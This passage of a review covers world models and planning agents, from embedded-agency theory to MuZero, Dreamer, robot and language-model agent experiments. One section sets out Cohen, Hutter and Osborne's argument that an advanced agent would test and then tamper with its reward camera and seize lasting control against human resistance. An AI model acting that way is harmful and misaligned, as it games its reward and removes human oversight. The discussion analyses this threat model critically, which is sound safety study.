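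Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went further in 2012 and let the universe's computation run the agent. In their most extreme version, the agent is only a collection of bits that the universe can overwrite like any others. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) accept that this seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful.

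### Reward as part of the environment

An agent's actions can change its environment, including the source of its reward if that is part of the environment. Suppose the robot's reward comes from a camera that looks for a flag at the goal, and the trip ends when the robot reaches the goal. If the robot spends five steps mounting a photograph of the flag in front of the camera, it receives a reward of 1 at every step from then on. With γ = 0.9, this is worth 0.9⁵/(1 − 0.9), or about 5.9, while taking the road is worth 0.81.

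If the reward depends only on the camera's output, covering the camera is the better policy. The robot's model is correct, so this isn't model exploitation. A more accurate model of the camera would only make the plan more reliable.

Even if the designers meant the reward to depend on the robot's position, the robot has to learn what its reward depends on, and its past experience fits both answers. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne built an argument on this ambiguity in 2022. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains it by imagining a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. The box removes the difficulty of measuring what people care about. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward.

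The agent can explain its past rewards in two ways. On the "distal" hypothesis, reward equals the number on the box, and on the "proximal" one, it equals the number the camera sees. The argument that the agent will end up seizing control of the camera needs six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it seeks information that is worth the cost.
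3. It isn't overwhelmingly biased towards the distal hypothesis from the start.
4. It can test the two hypotheses cheaply.
5. Its actions are varied enough that some plan would give it lasting control over its reward, even if people resist.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent will beat a weaker one in any contest that it is possible to win.

Under the first four assumptions, the agent tries an experiment such as holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward matches the number on the paper, so the agent drops the distal hypothesis. Under the last two, it then makes sure nobody can ever take the paper away. It can always use more resources to make its control a little more secure. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* gives defence against a comet as an example, and warns that such an agent could leave people without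 the energy to grow food.

A quick test makes even an unlikely hypothesis worth checking. The robot would need to be about 14 per cent confident that the photograph would work before covering its camera for good without a test, but if it can find out in one step, 2 per cent is enough to justify trying.

The conclusion depends on the assumptions, and Cohen describes cases in which they fail. For a chess program, "reward comes from winning" is far simpler than a theory about a computer on Earth that records the results, so the program has no reason to test the more complicated theory. A sufficiently short-sighted agent wouldn't experiment either. With γ = 0.5, the robot values the photograph at about 0.06 and the road at 0.25. Cohen has also designed an agent to violate the second assumption.

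One of the interviewers suggests covering the camera a few times during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replies that the agent could then believe that reward is what the camera sees, except when someone has told it that the reward doesn't count. This hypothesis fits the data just as well, though it is slightly more complicated. Enough complications of this kind might make the agent disregard the proximal hypothesis, and Cohen would like to see research on whether this works.

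Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* disputes the premise that trained agents seek reward. Many algorithms use reward only to adjust the policy during training, and the resulting policy need not represent reward or aim for it. A robot trained this way may have learned to cross rivers rather than to seek reward. A note added in 2023 restricts the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly towards whatever earned more reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on an online forum, cites the writer Gwern's view that reward is the target of a broad range of algorithms. Agents that plan in a world model are the clearest candidates for seeking reward, because they calculate expected reward before each choice.

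In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen answers that an agent can't do some tasks without attending to reward. An agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games has to work out from the score what counts as success in each. Cohen also finds it implausible that an agent could gain far more reward than any person without trying to. But using the score to learn what to do doesn't make the score the goal. A person can know that a drug would feel rewarding and still refuse it. The argument doesn't settle the empirical question of whether training produces agents of this kind.

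Turner's objection is about what training produces, so it doesn't change the definition of an optimal policy. If the reward is the camera's signal, a robot that ignores the photograph and crosses the river is suboptimal, even though its designers would prefer that behavior.

### Agents that predict their own actions

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, published in November 2025, proposes a repair for one part of the problem. An ordinary Bayesian agent has beliefs about its environment and treats its own actions as free choices. An embedded Bayesian agent has beliefs about whole "universes". Each universe (λ) gives probabilities for the agent's actions as well as for its percepts, which are the observations and rewards it receives. With h for the history so far, a for an action and e for a percept, the agent proceeds as follows:

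1. It averages the universes, weighted by its beliefs, into a mixture ρ.
2. It uses ρ(a | h), its self-model, to predict its own next action.
3. After it acts, it raises the weights of the universes that predicted the action well.
4. It uses ρ(e | h, a), its environment model, to predict the percept, and updates the weights again when the percept arrives.

To plan, the agent keeps the environment model but replaces the self-model with a candidate policy π, and looks for the π with the highest value. This policy is its "embedded best response".

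The update after the agent's own action matters when the environment contains similar agents. Suppose two robots from the same factory reach a damaged bridge, and each must decide, without seeing the other's choice, whether to help repair it. The first robot gives these weights to the possible outcomes:

| First robot | Second robot | Weight | First robot's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs | Repairs | 0.45 | 0.6 |
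| Repairs | Doesn't | 0.05 | 0 |
| Doesn't | Repairs | 0.05 | 1 |
| Doesn't | Doesn't | 0.45 | 0.2 |

If the first robot repairs the bridge, the probability that the second does too is 0.45/0.5 = 0.9, so repairing is worth 0.54. Not repairing is worth 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.28, so the embedded agent repairs the bridge. A robot that doesn't count its own choice as evidence puts the probability that the other repairs the bridge at 0.5 either way. It values repairing at 0.3 and not repairing at 0.6, so it doesn't repair the bridge.

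Philosophers disagree about which robot is right. The first follows evidential decision theory and considers what an action would indicate about the world. The second follows causal decision theory and considers only what the action would cause. The evidential answer is attractive for exact copies, since the two outcomes in which the copies act differently can't occur. In other cases, a correlation can mislead. If robots have mostly repaired bridges that were about to collapse, a decision to repair becomes evidence of a collapse, even though repairs help. The paper uses the evidential approach partly because it gives agents new ways to cooperate, and partly because current predictive models already estimate probabilities of this kind.

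To avoid dividing by zero, as with the two bills, the paper requires ρ to give every possible history a positive probability, a condition it calls a "grain of uncertainty". Including one universe in which everything happens at random is enough. The prediction for the $10 bill is then well defined, but it may still be wrong.

The main theorems need a further condition, a "grain of truth", meaning that the mixture gives some weight to the true universe. The agent's predictions then converge to the true probabilities, even if the universe contains other learning agents. The paper also proves that a group of such agents gets arbitrarily close to a state in which each does the best it can given its own beliefs. Those beliefs can remain wrong about actions that nobody takes, so the agents may still fall short of the optimal policy.

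A grain of truth is hard to guarantee because the agents' hypotheses refer to one another. If the first robot adds the second robot's policy to its hypotheses, the first robot's best policy may change. The second robot then has to add that new policy to its hypotheses, which may change the second robot's behaviour, and so on. AIXI lacks a grain of truth in any world that contains another AIXI, because it considers only environments that are simpler to compute than itself.

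Wyeth and Hutter show how prediction can fail without a grain of truth. They study joint AIXI, which uses a universal mixture to predict actions and percepts as a single sequence. In their test environment, each reward equals the agent's last action, 0 or 1. They prove that for some sequence of actions, the probability joint AIXI assigns to the correct sequence of rewards shrinks to zero. Rescaling its predictions to add up to 1 solves the problem in deterministic environments. The harmful action sequence is incomputable and chosen by an adversary, so joint AIXI may never choose it itself.

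One known way to obtain a grain of truth is to use a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can consult it, such as whether a program outputs 1 with probability above one half. When the probability is exactly one half, the oracle may answer at random, which prevents contradictions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* adapts this idea to embedded agents and also constructs an alternative, the reflective universal inductor, which can make predictions about universes whose agents use the inductor itself. The paper proves that this inductor exists and that the resulting hypotheses include all computable universes.

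Wyeth and Hutter point out that some reflective oracles are limit computable, so an earlier variant of AIXI based on them can be approximated step by step. But that variant is still impractical because it assumes unlimited computation, and they think it is unclear how the variant would treat improvements to itself.

The embedded agent is also more separate from its environment than its name suggests. It still alternates between actions and percepts. When it plans, it uses the candidate policy in place of its self-model at every future step, so the robot assumes it will keep following its plan even if the self-model predicts that a fall would damage its controller. Its reward is still part of what it perceives, so the photograph in front of the camera is as attractive as before.

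## Experiments in games, simulated control and robotics

The definition of an optimal agent assumes that the agent is separate from its environment. Games and simulators come close to meeting this assumption, since a chess program isn't part of the game it plays in the way that a robot beside a river is part of its environment. Researchers also usually have the true dynamics of a game or simulator as a computer program. They can therefore run the same agent with its learned model and with the real dynamics and measure the difference, which nobody can do for a bridge whose p is unknown.

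### Learning to play without the rules

AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind, became superhuman at Go, chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) by searching through possible continuations. Its designers gave it the rules, and its search used them to work out the position after each move, to find the legal moves and to recognise the end of a game. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced all of this with a learned model. Their program, MuZero, has three parts:

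- The representation function turns recent observations, such as the last few board positions, into a list of numbers called the hidden state.
- The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible action, and returns a reward and the next hidden state.
- The prediction function takes a hidden state and returns a probability for each action and an estimate of value.

MuZero runs 800 simulations to choose a move in a board game. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows moves that have a high average value, a high predicted probability or few earlier visits. When it reaches an untried move, the dynamics function adds one new hidden state to the tree. MuZero then uses the estimated value of that state to update the average of every move that led to it. The search recommends the moves it visited most often.

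MuZero trains on games it has played. From a recorded position, it applies the dynamics function to the next five actions played in the game. It learns to match its predicted rewards to the real ones and its action probabilities to those from the search. In board games, it also learns to match its predicted value to the final result. The hidden state doesn't have to resemble a board, so the training objective is close to value equivalence.

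MuZero still gets the list of legal moves in the current position from the environment. Deeper in the search tree it may try illegal moves, but it soon stops giving them much probability because they never occur in its games.

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi. In Go it became slightly stronger, even though its network did less computation per position. Schrittwieser and colleagues then gave both programs up to 10 seconds per move, about 100 times as long as in training. MuZero still matched AlphaZero, which has a perfect model of the game. Longer searches test a learned model harder because they have more opportunities to find a position that the model overrates.

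Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained MuZero on 57 Atari video games. It beat the best earlier program, which was model-free, in 42 of them. But searching before each move helped much less than in Go. Scores rose slightly up to about 100 simulations and then levelled off, and MuZero played well even when it followed its learned policy without searching. They suggest that the model is less accurate in Atari and that the policy has already learned most of what search would add. The comparison with a perfect model covers only Go, so it can't separate these explanations.

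Search also helps during training. In Ms. Pac-Man, a version of MuZero that used Q-learning instead of search learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score.

These experiments show that a learned model can replace known rules without loss of playing strength, at least in deterministic board games where a program can practise a million times without risk. MuZero's dynamics function predicts a single next state, and the paper leaves random outcomes to future work. A program could play equally well even if its model were wrong about positions that good players never reach.

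### Policies trained inside a model

Dreamer, another series of agents from DeepMind, trains its policy on simulated experience and doesn't search when it acts. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, report that the third version, DreamerV3, outperformed specialised methods across more than 150 tasks, using the same settings for every task.

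The best-known task is to find a diamond in Minecraft, a video game set in randomly generated worlds. The player must collect wood, stone and iron and make a series of tools before mining a diamond. DreamerV3 was the first algorithm to do this without human examples or a designed sequence of easier lessons. According to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, every Dreamer agent found diamonds within 100 million steps. Strong competing methods made iron pickaxes but never found a diamond. Scientific American (2025) reports that Dreamer needs about nine days of continuous play to find a diamond, while an expert human needs 20 to 30 minutes.

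Dreamer's model learns to reconstruct its observations and to predict rewards and values. When the researchers stopped each signal in turn from shaping the model's internal states, they found that Dreamer relies mostly on reconstruction. MuZero does not reconstruct observations at all, so an agent can succeed with or without reconstruction.

DreamerV3 still learned from its own play in the real game. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, removed real play altogether. They trained their agent, Dreamer 4, in three phases:

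1. They trained a model to predict video from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, including the players' mouse and keyboard actions.
2. They added a policy that imitates the players and a reward model that predicts when a player completes one of 20 tasks.
3. They improved the policy by reinforcement learning on rollouts from the model, which they kept fixed.

Some details of this design make the model harder to exploit. Half of the training sequences show a player completing a task, and a model that learned from these would predict success too often. The world model therefore learns its dynamics only from the other half, which the designers did not select for success. Its predictions depend on the agent's actions but not on the task the agent is pursuing. The training also penalises the policy for behaving very differently from the recorded humans, because the model has little data on such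 behaviour.

An experienced player needs about 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions, to find a diamond in Minecraft. Dreamer 4 discounts rewards by a factor of 0.997 per action, so a reward 1,000 actions away counts for 5 per cent of its full value, and one 24,000 actions away for almost nothing. The agent doesn't have to plan that far ahead because its designers give it a fixed sequence of intermediate tasks.

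Dreamer 4 played 1,000 one-hour games. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90 per cent of them and an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent, and it found a diamond in 0.7 per cent. An agent built on the pretrained vision-language model Gemma 3 imitated the same players and made an iron pickaxe in 11 per cent of games.

That comparison involves two different networks, so a fairer test of simulated training compares the full agent with the same agent after phase 2. Phase 3 made the agent more successful and faster, and helped most with the hardest items.

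Hafner and colleagues also tested Dreamer 4's world model by having a person play inside it. The person completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 in the best earlier model. After a player placed a few blocks, the earlier model tended to fill in large structures that nobody had built. Dreamer 4's model also makes mistakes, as items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason, and its predictions are based on only the last 9.6 seconds.

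Hafner and colleagues' results show that an agent can use a model to improve on the behaviour in its data without trying anything in the real environment. This matters for robots, whose mistakes can be expensive. The results don't show how much reward the agent lost because of the model's errors, since Hafner and colleagues didn't train the same policy in the real game for comparison.

### Learned models for real robots

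*Fast World Planner* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes SWAN, an agent that plans in a learned model while it moves. Its policy proposes several different sequences of actions, and the planner tries random variations of them in the model. The planner scores each sequence by its predicted rewards plus an estimate of the final value, moves the proposals towards the highest-scoring sequences and repeats. The agent then executes one action and plans again.

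On 31 simulated control tasks with complex bodies, including humanoids and a running dog, SWAN outperformed earlier planners of this kind with half as many rounds of refinement. Kong and colleagues then moved it from simulation to a physical four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2, without further training. The robot walked stably at the requested speeds, and the system made an average of 308 control decisions per second. This is good evidence that such control can transfer to the real world, but walking at a set speed tests quick corrections more than long plans.

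A world model can also be used to test policies trained elsewhere. *ProWorld* (2026) compared robots' success rates in a learned model with their real success rates for 12 combinations of policy and task. The correlation was 0.95, versus 0.67 and 0.33 for two other models.

A high correlation doesn't make the simulated rates correct. The fitted line in *ProWorld* is

simulated success = 0.82 × real success + 10.5 percentage points

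so the model would give a policy that always fails in reality a success rate of about 11 per cent. Before the training data included failed attempts, the figure was about 18 per cent. A designer who only wants to pick the best of several policies can live with such an error, since it leaves their order mostly intact. It matters more when the designer needs to know whether a policy is safe enough to use.

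*Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (2026) reviews the benchmarks and finds none that shows whether these robots would do just as well without a model. The right experiment would compare, separately for each ability, a policy that predicts before it acts with an otherwise similar policy that goes straight from observation to action. Some benchmarks test only one of these policies, and others score the predictions without letting a robot act on them.

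### Good predictions and bad decisions

Experiments show that a model can be accurate on average and still mislead a planner, as the theorems on model error allow.

*World-in-World* (2025) let agents act on the predictions of video-generating models in four simulated environments and counted how many tasks the agents completed. Controllability, meaning how closely the predicted video follows the agent's actions, mattered more for success than visual quality. Further training on recorded actions and observations also helped more than switching to a better video generator. In *WorldArena* (2026), the commercial models Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6 made the most attractive videos but showed limited gains on measures relevant to robots. A survey, *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), concludes that visual plausibility is only a weak guide to usefulness in control. This makes sense because a video of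 the robot crossing its bridge can look perfect whether p is 0.5 or 0.95.

Numerical prediction error measures a model more directly, but the model with the smallest error isn't reliably the best for planning either. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three trained versions of LeWorldModel, which predicts compressed states instead of images. For nearby goals, the versions with smaller one-step errors planned better. For distant goals, the version with the smallest one-step error planned worst. The versions also differed in how much of the past they could use, so accuracy may not explain the differences in planning.

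*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) followed up on the finding that the planner reached 94 per cent of goals 25 steps away but only 26 per cent of goals 100 steps away. It concludes that the fault lay in the objective the planner used to compare imagined outcomes, and that the model needed no improvement. The robot whose critic undervalued the halfway point had the same problem, since it chose the wrong route even though its model was correct.

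Accuracy matters when the errors are large. *How Latent Transition Geometry Matters for Planning in World Models* (2026) varied a scaling factor inside the model. Setting it to zero increased the error of five-step predictions and reduced success in all nine test settings. But models with similar five-step errors still had different success rates, and which model did better depended on the task. The results in *FF-JEPA* (2026) are also mixed. On one benchmark, the model with the largest prediction errors was the second-best for planning, and on another, the most accurate model was also the best.

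These studies compare small numbers of models that often differ in several ways, so they can't establish what makes a model good for planning, but some suggest what to look for. In two of the tests in *FF-JEPA*, the best model was the one that most clearly represented the object being moved, in a form the planner could use. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) proposes a measure called the plannable range, which researchers can calculate before running the agent. The paper predicted at least 95 per cent success on tasks with a positive range and at most 30 per cent on tasks with a range of zero. Seven of eight predictions for new tasks were correct.

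Training a model to avoid the problem is harder. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) tested a new training objective against two alternatives on 256 episodes per task, and none of its eight main comparisons confirmed a benefit.

### Humans, language models and a perfect simulator

Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, test what agents have learned about an environment by giving them new problems in it. Their method, WorldTest, has two phases. The agent first explores without a reward or a time limit, and can reset the environment at any time. It then works toward a definite goal in a modified version of the environment.

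They applied the method in AutumnBench, a set of 43 small grid worlds with three tasks each:

- The agent watches a sequence of frames with parts of the later ones hidden, and picks the correct content for the hidden part of the final frame from six options.
- One rule of the environment changes while the agent is acting, and the agent has to notice and report when the change first became visible.
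- The agent has to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement.

Humans scored 90.2 per cent overall, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 39.9 per cent and o3 scored 27.5 per cent. Both AIs are language models that reason in text before answering. Neither is among the strongest models any more, so the size of the gap may be out of date. The comparison also favours the humans, because their score on each problem is the 80th percentile of 20 people's attempts, which represents a good and attentive player, while each model had one attempt.

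The tasks differ greatly in difficulty. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 55.8 per cent on planning and 19.8 per cent on detecting changes. The planning score is less impressive given that an agent acting at random reached the goal within 1,000 steps about 40 per cent of the time.

Warrier and colleagues attribute the gap to how the models explore and how they revise their beliefs. People reset the environment and waited to see what would happen more often than the models did, perhaps to test hypotheses. The models often kept to rules they had inferred earlier, even when they recognised that new observations contradicted those rules. Poor exploration probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since o3 had a higher overall score than Claude 4 Sonnet despite triggering fewer of the environments' rules while exploring (78.4 per cent, compared with 82.5 per cent).

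Warrier and colleagues gave one agent the true simulator of each environment, so it had no need to explore. It still did significantly worse than the humans on all three tasks. It used the simulator in simple ways. To plan, it searched systematically through action sequences of up to ten steps, so it couldn't find longer solutions. To detect a change, it simulated the old and new rules side by side and reported the first difference. In an environment with random events, the two simulations can differ by chance before any rule has changed.

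This agent's performance is therefore not an upper limit for agents with perfect knowledge of the dynamics. It shows that an agent with such knowledge can still perform badly if it reasons badly. The language models' low scores could likewise come from a bad world model, bad reasoning or both, and the benchmark alone can't be used to determine which.

### How much failure comes from the search

To separate the causes, researchers have to change one part of an agent and keep the rest fixed. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu and colleagues) proves that watching an unchanged agent is not enough in general. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (Yin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) keeps the world model fixed and changes the planner.

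They define model error as the lowest failure rate that any planner could achieve with the same model, the same way of scoring outcomes and the same computing budget. The original planner's remaining failures are search error. Nobody can try every planner, but a single better one gives a bound on each quantity:

- model error ≤ the new planner's failure rate
- search error ≥ the original planner's failure rate − the new planner's failure rate

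The original planner uses the cross-entropy method. It draws a batch of random action sequences, simulates each in the model, keeps the best and draws the next batch around them. On one task, it simulates 9,000 sequences before acting.

Yin and colleagues found a flaw in how the planner draws actions. In all three models they studied, each prediction covers a block of five actions. Neighbouring actions in the training data are usually similar, so the five add up to a clear movement. The planner draws all five independently, so they largely cancel out. If each action has a standard deviation of 1, the average of five independent draws has a standard deviation of 1/√5, or about 0.45, compared with 0.89 in the training data. The planner therefore rarely tries movements as large as the ones the model learned from.

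Their new planner draws one action per block and repeats it five times. They tested it with the three models on Push-T, in which the agent pushes a T-shaped object into position, and on two navigation tasks, Wall and PointMaze.

| Task | Episodes | Failures with original planner | Failures with new planner | Share of failures due to search, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 396 | 65 | 43 | 34% |
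| Wall and PointMaze | 792 | 70 | 18 | 74% |
| All | 1,188 | 135 | 61 | 55% |

The 55 per cent is an estimate from a limited number of episodes, with a statistical lower limit of 38 per cent. The improvement disappeared when Yin and colleagues made the new planner start with movements as small as the original's, so it depended on the size of those movements. On Wall, the new planner removed 11 of one model's 13 failures. Keeping the old planner and giving the model a newer predictor removed only 2. Researchers who rank world models by success rate may therefore be largely measuring the planner.

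The model may not have caused all of the remaining 61 failures, because a still better planner might avoid some of them. The definition also counts some failures as search error that others would attribute to the model. When Yin and colleagues tried repeated actions with a different planner, which executes the single sequence that the model scores best, its successes on Push-T fell from 52 to 34 out of 96. In the 24 episodes they examined closely, about a third of its planned movements were larger than any in the training data, and the outcomes were, by the planner's own measure, about four times as far from the goal as the model had predicted.

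This is model exploitation. Yin and colleagues count it as search error because the cross-entropy planner avoided it while using the same model. Zhu and colleagues' definition is based on how much the same planner would lose if it had the true dynamics. With true predictions, the planner would not have overrated these sequences, so under that definition much of the error would count as model error. A designer can use Yin and colleagues' split to estimate how much a better planner could gain, and Zhu and colleagues' to estimate how much a better model could gain.

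### Replacing predictions with the truth

*pico-WAM* (Pandya, 2026) measures the gain from a better model by using the true simulator. The agent, which performs the block-pushing task Push-T, is a small world action model, a single network that both proposes actions and predicts their consequences. At each step it considers 256 sequences of 12 actions, most of them small variations on what its policy proposes, and scores them by where the model predicts the block will end up.

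The simulator can replace the learned model when the agent generates proposals, when it scores them, or both. Pandya tested all the combinations with 15 separately trained agents and measured coverage, the largest share of the target that the block covers during an episode. Using the simulator's exact states only for scoring raised coverage by 12.2 percentage points. Using them only for generating proposals brought no detectable gain. In this agent, the model errors that reduce coverage most are those that affect the choice between plans.

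One cause is that the training demonstrations contain only the actions a demonstrator chose, while a planner has to judge many others. Pandya therefore added simulated branches, in which the agent departs from a demonstration with slightly altered actions. On recorded demonstrations, the models with and without this extra data predicted about equally well, so a test on those alone would have missed nearly all of the improvement. On random actions, the extra data cut the error in the block's position and angle to about a third. The correlation between the models' ranking of possible plans and the true ranking rose from 0.49 to 0.80, and coverage rose from 43.8 to 78.4 per cent.

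Coverage also depended on where the search started. With a perfect simulator, it was 89.9 per cent when the agent began each search from a fresh proposal by the policy, but only 49.4 per cent when it began from its previous plan. This fits the finding on Wall and PointMaze that many failures come from the search, and shows that the main source of failure can differ between two versions of one agent.

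Pandya also compared the planner with a policy that copies the demonstrator. This policy reached 78.3 per cent coverage, practically the same as the planner with the extra data, but completed the task less often (23.3 per cent of episodes against 32.8). Diffusion Policy, a stronger imitation method, completed it more often than the planner. The result was clearer in a second task, in which a simulated robot arm opens a door. More varied data raised the planner's success rate from 78.6 to 88.2 per cent, but the imitating policy, which makes no predictions, succeeded 98.6 per cent of the time.

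## Experiments with language-model agents

A language model can serve as a world model in any task whose states and actions people can describe in words. It learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far. If that text describes the robot at the bridge and ends with its decision to cross, the continuation describes what happens next, so the model serves as p_f. If the text ends just before the decision, the continuation is an action, and the same model serves as the policy. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) treats world modelling and action selection as the same kind of prediction with different inputs and targets.

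A language model learns a lot about the consequences of actions from general text, and it can learn more from records of real interactions. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), the Qwen Team trained two language models to simulate the environments that software agents work in, across seven domains. Such models often predict the meaning of a state rather than its exact wording. In *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026), a model predicted the state of a simulated household but left out the objects' identification numbers. When the next state was a user's reply, the model considered several possible replies and then wrote out a likely one. A rollout like this contains only one outcome, so a planner has to sample many rollouts to estimate how likely an outcome is.

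An agent can use a world model's predictions to choose between actions or, as *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes, to screen an action it has already proposed. Researchers have tested both uses, but it is hard to determine how much of an agent's success comes from the predictions.

### Flight search with and without simulation

Deng and colleagues tested SIMURA, their web-browsing agent, in late 2024 with the language model GPT-4o in every role. For the main test, GPT-4o also generated 90 flight-search questions with three to eight requirements each. There was no answer key because flight prices change constantly, so a language model judged whether the pages the agent had seen supported its answer and whether the answer met the requirements.

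The table gives the percentage of correct answers or completed tasks, including two further tests with 100 tasks each.

| Agent | Flight search | Questions across several websites | General web tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowsingAgent | 0 | 17.0 | 12 |
| SIMURA without simulation | 14.4 | 20.2 | 19 |
| SIMURA with simulation | 32.2 | 29.8 | 23 |

BrowsingAgent, an existing open-source agent, scored 0 on flight search. This is weak evidence about world models, because 93 per cent of its runs ended in repeated errors operating the browser. SIMURA failed this way in only 1 per cent of runs, with or without simulation.

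The two versions of SIMURA, with and without simulation, make a better comparison. Simulation raised the number of correct flight answers from 13 to 29. On general web tasks, the gain was only 4 tasks out of 100, which could easily be chance.

But even these two versions differ in more than the world model. Without simulation, the agent accepts the first action its policy proposes. With simulation, it draws 20 proposals, merges the duplicates, predicts only the next page for each one and has the critic score each predicted page 20 times. Some of the gain may come from having several proposals or from the critic's repeated scoring. Isolating the world model's effect would require a version in which the critic scores the same proposals without the predicted pages.

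Loops also affected the result. Deng and colleagues stopped a run when the agent took the same action three times in a row, which happened in 44 per cent of runs without simulation and 19 per cent with it. A simple rule against repeating actions might have achieved part of the improvement with almost no extra computation.

Performance also depends on the prompts. When Deng and colleagues used reasoning models for planning without simulation, the agent answered 1 per cent of the flight questions correctly with o1 and 3 per cent with o3-mini, far fewer than with GPT-4o. They also found that planning with simulation got worse on newer versions of GPT-4o, perhaps because those versions respond differently to the same prompts.

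### Separating the prediction from the extra text

In *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, Chen and Chen (2026) kept the planner fixed and changed only the short note it received about each possible action. They used ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent finds, cleans, heats and moves household objects. A planning program with access to every object's location worked out the best action at 1,590 decision points. Each decision offered four actions, one of them impossible at that moment. The same language model wrote the predictions and scored the actions.

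The table shows the percentage of decisions that each model got right.

| Note about each action | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| Neutral filler text | 66.5 | 85.2 | 85.2 |
| The model's own prediction | 66.5 | 85.2 | 85.3 |
| Its prediction for a different action | 62.5 | 78.2 | 77.0 |
| The true outcome | 78.7 | 93.8 | 93.3 |

The notes clearly influenced the scores, since true outcomes helped and mismatched predictions hurt. But a model's own predictions helped no more than filler. They came from the same knowledge as its scores, so they added no evidence, just as the robot learns nothing new about its bridge from a million simulated crossings.

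Predictions were most useful when they correctly identified whether an action would work at all. Llama predicted success for 86 per cent of the impossible actions. The two larger models made this mistake about a quarter of the time, but they were best at predicting failure for impossible actions they had already scored lowest. Predictions written by Qwen raised Llama's accuracy by 5 points, because they contained knowledge that Llama lacked.

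Over whole games, a model's own predictions did help. Qwen solved 81.3 per cent of 134 new games when it scored actions without notes, 90.3 per cent with its own predictions and 88.8 per cent with true outcomes. But when it went to a new place because it had predicted that the object it needed was there, the prediction was right only 32 per cent of the time. With a note that just repeated what the agent had last seen in each place, it solved 87.3 per cent. Chen and Chen conclude that, when the agent has to choose an action, the predictions help mostly by repeating information it already has.

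With Gemma, predictions raised success from 70.9 to 76.9 per cent. But Gemma solved 77.6 per cent of the games when it took its most likely action without any scoring, so the predictions only made up for the harm that scoring had done. Without this simpler agent, the comparison would have made simulation look more useful than it was.

### A simulator that knows more than the agent

If a model's own predictions do little to help an agent, a separately trained simulator might help more. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Seer* with agents that answer questions by searching the web. They trained one model on 700,000 real tool calls to predict what a search or a page visit would return. They trained another to estimate the value of an agent's situation, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and a discount factor of 0.95 per step. At each decision, the agent simulates several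 actions and carries out only the one with the highest estimated value.

Their experiments include a control that SIMURA's lacked, in which the estimator scores the proposals without predictions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GAIA, a set of research questions, for four sizes of Qwen3.5 with four proposals per decision.

| How the agent chooses | 4B | 9B | 122B | 397B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
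| Agent alone | 13.6 | 22.3 | 67.0 | 68.9 |
| Estimator, no predictions | 23.3 | 31.1 | 68.0 | 72.8 |
| Estimator, predicted responses | 29.1 | 35.9 | 68.0 | 76.7 |
| Estimator, real responses | 38.8 | 45.6 | 72.8 | 71.8 |

The smallest agent gained 15.5 points, 5.8 from predictions and the rest from having several proposals and a trained estimator. Across all eight agents tested, predictions added between 0 and 5.8 points, though some of these differences amount to only one or two questions.

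Zhou and colleagues also prompted the two smallest Qwen agents to simulate and evaluate their own actions. Average accuracy over five benchmarks fell from 8.3 to 8.0 per cent for the 4B agent and from 14.2 to 13.9 per cent for the 9B agent. This fits Chen and Chen's finding that a prediction helps an agent choose when it contains something the agent doesn't know.

With 32 proposals per decision, the 4B agent's score on GAIA rose to 41.7 per cent. But in 14 of 40 combinations of agent and benchmark, some smaller number of proposals worked better than 32. A wider search creates more opportunities for model exploitation. Seer reduces tool calls by using extra computation to make predictions, and Zhou and colleagues did not give the competing methods the same amount of computation.

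### Agents with an exact simulator

SIMURA and Seer simulate at every decision. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, agents could choose whether to simulate. The researchers tested nine models that handle both images and text. The tasks were crossing a frozen lake, finding the way through a house, moving objects with a robot arm, and Sokoban. The simulator was a copy of the task's real environment, so its predictions were exact.

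Each model did the tasks without the simulator and then with optional access to it. The table gives averages over the four tasks for five of the models.

| Model | Runs in which it used the simulator | Success without access | Success with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 99.6% | 35% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% |

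Of the nine models, six did worse with access, two did slightly better and one did equally well. When the researchers required the models to simulate each action before taking it, average success fell further in every task.

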